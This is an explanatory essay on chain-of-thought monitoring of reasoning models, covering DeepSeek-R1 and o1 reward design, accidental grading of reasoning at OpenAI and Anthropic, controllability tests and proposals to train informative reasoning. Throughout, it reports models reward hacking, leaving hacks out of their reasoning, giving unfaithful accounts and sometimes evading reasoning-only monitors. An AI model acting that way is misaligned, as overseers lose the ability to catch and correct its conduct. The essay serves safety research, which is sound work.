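
While training what was then its most advanced model, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o, a weaker model, could detect reward hacking by reading the stronger model's reasoning on programming tasks. In March 2025, *CoT Monitoring* reported that GPT-4o was very effective at this and did much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

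*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safeguards because it misses some misbehaviour. It also recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* lists changes in training procedure, data sources and scale among the possible threats to monitorability.

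### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it includes what influenced the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours answer C. A model might choose C because of the note and write a clear derivation that never mentions it. A reader couldn't detect the note's influence from the derivation, but could detect it if the model chose B when asked the same question without the note.

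*Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, includes tests that intervene in this way, tests of how a model reached its answer, and tests of properties of its output. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens may give an overseer less information.

Researchers can also measure faithfulness by checking whether a model's reasoning mentions its reward hacks. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which reports that the reasoning failed to mention 11.2 per cent of reward hacks at the start of a small experimental training run. A monitor relying on the model's own mentions of its hacks could therefore have caught at most about eight in nine. *CoT Monitoring* leaves open whether chains of thought are fully faithful, but concludes that they contain useful evidence.

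### What RL and cold-start examples do to the text

RL on final answers neither rewards clear text nor penalises text that reveals a problem. R1-Zero's mixed-language traces were hard to read, but its reward did not favour leaving out steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language mixing was particularly common when the RL questions came in several languages. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a possible unintended benefit of RL on checkable answers.

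Cold-start data directly shape the wording of a model's reasoning, because the SFT loss counts every token of an example. If the examples often contain "let me check", the model becomes more likely to write the phrase, whether or not the check that follows affects the answer. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's self-reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate, which shows that such phrases can mislead even without a cold start.

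DeepSeek warned that users might trust R1 too much because of its first-person, conversational voice, and the same concern applies to people overseeing the model. The rewritten cold-start examples gave R1 much of the hesitant manner that makes a trace look like a candid record of how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek tried to keep those examples faithful to the original traces, but that does not ensure that the finished model's reasoning reflects what drives its answers.

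DeepSeek calculated its reward for keeping to one language as follows:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

For an English question, a trace with 180 English words out of 200 gets a language score of 0.9. DeepSeek added this score to the other rewards, so a correct answer with some Chinese in its reasoning still scored higher than a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English. But when all 16 answers to a question are correct and properly formatted, the language score alone determines their advantages, so training can strongly discourage even a slightly mixed trace.

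In DeepSeek's test of this reward, the model's language stayed consistent during RL, but its programming performance got slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this decline because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward measures only the choice of language, so a fluent English trace that omits the decisive step scores 1, higher than a bilingual trace that includes it.

### Two policies on rewarding the reasoning

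When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it argued that a hidden chain of thought could let the company monitor the model for problems such as attempts to manipulate a user. OpenAI said the model had to be free to express its reasoning unaltered for this to work, so "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It hid the reasoning partly because it did not want users to see text that might break its rules.

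For safety, DeepSeek labelled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and trained a reward model on the labels. This model scores the entire response, including the reasoning, whereas the helpfulness reward covers only the final answer, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

| | OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shown to users | A summary | The full text |
| Helpfulness reward | No user preferences trained onto the reasoning, by OpenAI's stated rule | Scores the final answer only |
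| Safety reward | Scores the answer without seeing the reasoning | Scores the reasoning and the answer |
| Language reward | Not disclosed | Scores the reasoning |
| SFT on chains of thought | Confirmed for safety training | Two stages |

Each policy suits how its developer releases the model. R1's reasoning is visible, so dangerous instructions in it would be as usable as those in an answer, even if the model refused at the end. OpenAI hides the reasoning text, so it can leave unpleasant content there and use it as evidence.

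The drawback of DeepSeek's policy is that a model can earn a better safety score either by reasoning differently or by writing less about what influences it, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. DeepSeek's 400-step limit on preference-based rewards reduced the pressure these rewards put on the model's reasoning, though the limit was not meant to protect monitoring.

Because OpenAI hides the full reasoning behind an answer, users cannot check that reasoning, and outside researchers have to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of what it contains. Hiding the reasoning also does not make it more faithful.

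### Whether safety examples fit OpenAI's rule

In its o1 announcement, OpenAI states a rule against training policy compliance into the chain of thought, but also reports that it taught o1 its safety policies by integrating them into the chain of thought. Deliberative alignment does this with SFT on reasoning that applies the policies. Taken literally, the rule forbids this, because the SFT loss makes every token of the compliant reasoning more likely. OpenAI does not reconcile the two statements in the announcement.

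In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described the commitment more narrowly, as not applying optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. OpenAI has also said that it aims to avoid grading chains of thought during RL. The RL stage of deliberative alignment meets that aim, since its reward model does not see the reasoning. The SFT stage still applies direct optimisation pressure to the reasoning, unless the term covers only rewards.

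A reasonable argument for treating SFT and RL differently is that SFT on safety examples shows the model how to apply a rule, whereas an RL penalty applies to the model's own writing and can teach it to stop writing such things. If the examples are few and a long round of RL on answers follows, the later training may also allow the model to reason in other ways.

But SFT can also teach a model to appear compliant. The examples train it to write about the policy before refusing, whatever would otherwise have caused the refusal. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, optimising chains of thought to be shorter, more readable or more consistent in style could stop them reflecting the model's actual reasoning. Cold-start examples are often used for these purposes, so the concern applies well beyond safety data.

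### When developers rewarded reasoning by mistake

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that during the RL of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, some of the language models that scored the answers also had access to the chains of thought, which broke OpenAI's own rule. The company discovered this when it built an automatic system to detect such errors and ran it on past training.

OpenAI found no clear damage. Whether the graders saw the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to their scores, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. When the company repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, the monitorability score did not change.

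Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had seen a draft of OpenAI's account, mostly agrees with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer writes that the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern about deploying these models, but that the tests could have missed a rare and important change.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of those, and the grader marked down only those attempts, they would make up 0.0015 per cent of all attempts, or 150 in every 10 million (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training suppressed mentions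 of such goals or of similarly worrying matters.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning, and nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model. The grading did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer finds this evidence compelling for those properties, but notes that RL may change rare admissions of misconduct at a different speed.

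Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function during training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. A policy against rewarding the reasoning therefore protects monitoring only if the developer also checks whether the reasoning reaches its graders.

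The Google run gives the clearest measurement of harm. During training, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26 per cent, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever set the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

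If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a slight improvement while the behaviour got worse. The run was small and not part of any production model's training, so it does not show how much the accidental grading changed Claude or GPT.

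### How much control models have over their reasoning

Even without such rewards, monitoring could fail if a model can control what its chain of thought reveals, an ability researchers call controllability. In its March 2026 study, OpenAI measured this ability by giving models instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks that pair these instructions with questions from existing benchmarks.

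*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* measures the share of reasoning traces that follow an instruction, such as to discuss a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Across 13 reasoning models, frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5 per cent of the time. Models often wrote that they were failing to follow the instruction and then kept failing, so misunderstanding does not explain the low scores.

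Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control declined as reasoning got longer. It also fell by more than a factor of ten during RL training of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small mathematics model. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time.

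The test measures whether a model can follow a user's instructions about its reasoning, which is easier to arrange than testing whether a model can hide harmful aims. Avoiding a word is also a narrow skill, and a model that lacks it could still omit an important influence on its answer from its reasoning, as in the example of the professor's note.

Later results are less reassuring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, quotes the model's system card, which reports that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The system card also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors that see only its reasoning, although OpenAI's researchers say that monitors that also see its actions still work reliably.

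Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still scores higher on control than all current models. Nobody knew its control was high when it was released because the test did not yet exist. The low scores in March therefore reflected the models OpenAI had tested, not reasoning models in general.

Researchers have suggested that accidental pressure on the reasoning during training explains some of the differences. In a comment on the post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, one of the researchers guesses that earlier Claude models had more control over their reasoning because Anthropic's training had put pressure on it. OpenAI's researchers attribute Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. If they are right, such pressure cannot be the whole explanation.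 *Astra is hard to monitor* counters that the drop in monitorability is too large for capability alone to explain.

### OpenAI's study of what makes monitoring harder

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) traced problems with monitorability to several stages of development. It used controllability and no-CoT capability (how much a model can do without writing any reasoning) as proxies for monitorability.

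No-CoT capability, a model's ability to do a task without written reasoning, matters because a monitor can read only what the model writes. A model that needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning to plan a harmful action has to write the plan somewhere in that text. If it can produce the same action without written steps, its chain of thought may contain no sign of the plan, even though the model was never trained to hide it.

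OpenAI found that pre-training and architecture affect how much a model can do without written reasoning. Base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) can do more without it, and some architectural changes have the same effect. RL and model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls its measures of both imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

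There is also evidence that pre-training affects monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can do without a chain of thought. This is awkward for developers, who pre-train models to lower perplexity. They cannot remove this source of the problem by choosing cold-start data and rewards carefully.

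Astra shows how large the change might be. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can do mathematics tasks that would take a person about 30 minutes. The essay puts the figure expected from Astra's general ability at 5 to 9 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the test material in training, which would inflate its estimate.

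Astra also uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which means it repeats some of its internal computation before writing each token. This lets it do more computation without producing more text. OpenAI believes the damage to monitorability has been minimal so far, but its November finding about architecture suggests that heavier use of such designs could do more damage.

The November result for RL seems to contradict the result for the OLMo model, whose controllability fell during RL. The kind of RL may explain the difference. As its name suggests, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math learned mathematics by RL from a base model, much as R1-Zero did, and such training does not reward following instructions. RL for a commercial model covers many more tasks, including following instructions about style and format. If skill at following these instructions carries over from answers to reasoning, controllability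 could rise even though no reward depends on the reasoning. Redwood Research calls this "spillover" and notes that researchers have already observed it.

### What model-generated data may pass on

The finding about model-generated data applies most directly to cold starts, because models write most cold-start traces. If a teacher model has learned to write its reasoning in a prescribed form or to leave certain things out, its traces can teach the student to do the same. Filtering for correct answers would not remove these traces, since reasoning can leave out something that influenced it and still reach the right answer.

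Redwood Research is concerned that because OpenAI sometimes uses SFT on outputs from its earlier models, later models could inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor, including from undiscovered training errors. The reviewer considers it very plausible that inheritance and spillover matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and therefore warns against focusing too much on preventing direct rewards.

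A commenter on the review argues that SFT on reasoning could do harm even if the teacher's traces were faithful, by teaching the model that its reasoning should look nice when it might otherwise have written openly about misconduct. In SFT's favour, the commenter adds that a model without such examples might start from the style of ordinary answers, which may be no more faithful. The commenter guesses that the effect is small if SFT comes before RL.

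R1's much larger second SFT stage was also followed by RL, but for only 1,700 steps, so the amount of later RL may matter as well as the order. Model-generated data is a broad category, so OpenAI's finding does not imply that a few thousand cold-start traces have the same effect as several hundred thousand examples. A developer could test whether size matters by running the same RL after cold starts of different sizes, then comparing controllability and the share of reward hacks that go unmentioned in the reasoning.

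### Training reasoning to be informative

In its pre-release tests of frontier models, the AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If monitorability declines even when developers do not train the reasoning, the case for never training it becomes weaker.

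Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which can be written for a given question as

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Z is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H is the entropy of the output, measured before and after reading the reasoning. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, its output has 1 bit of entropy. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer with 90 per cent confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

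This reward needs no labels or monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after different kinds of training, and it improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor.

The method still puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has tried to avoid. Reasoning can also make an output predictable without explaining it. In the example with the professor's note, reasoning that announced answer C at the start would make the output easy to predict even if it never mentioned the note.
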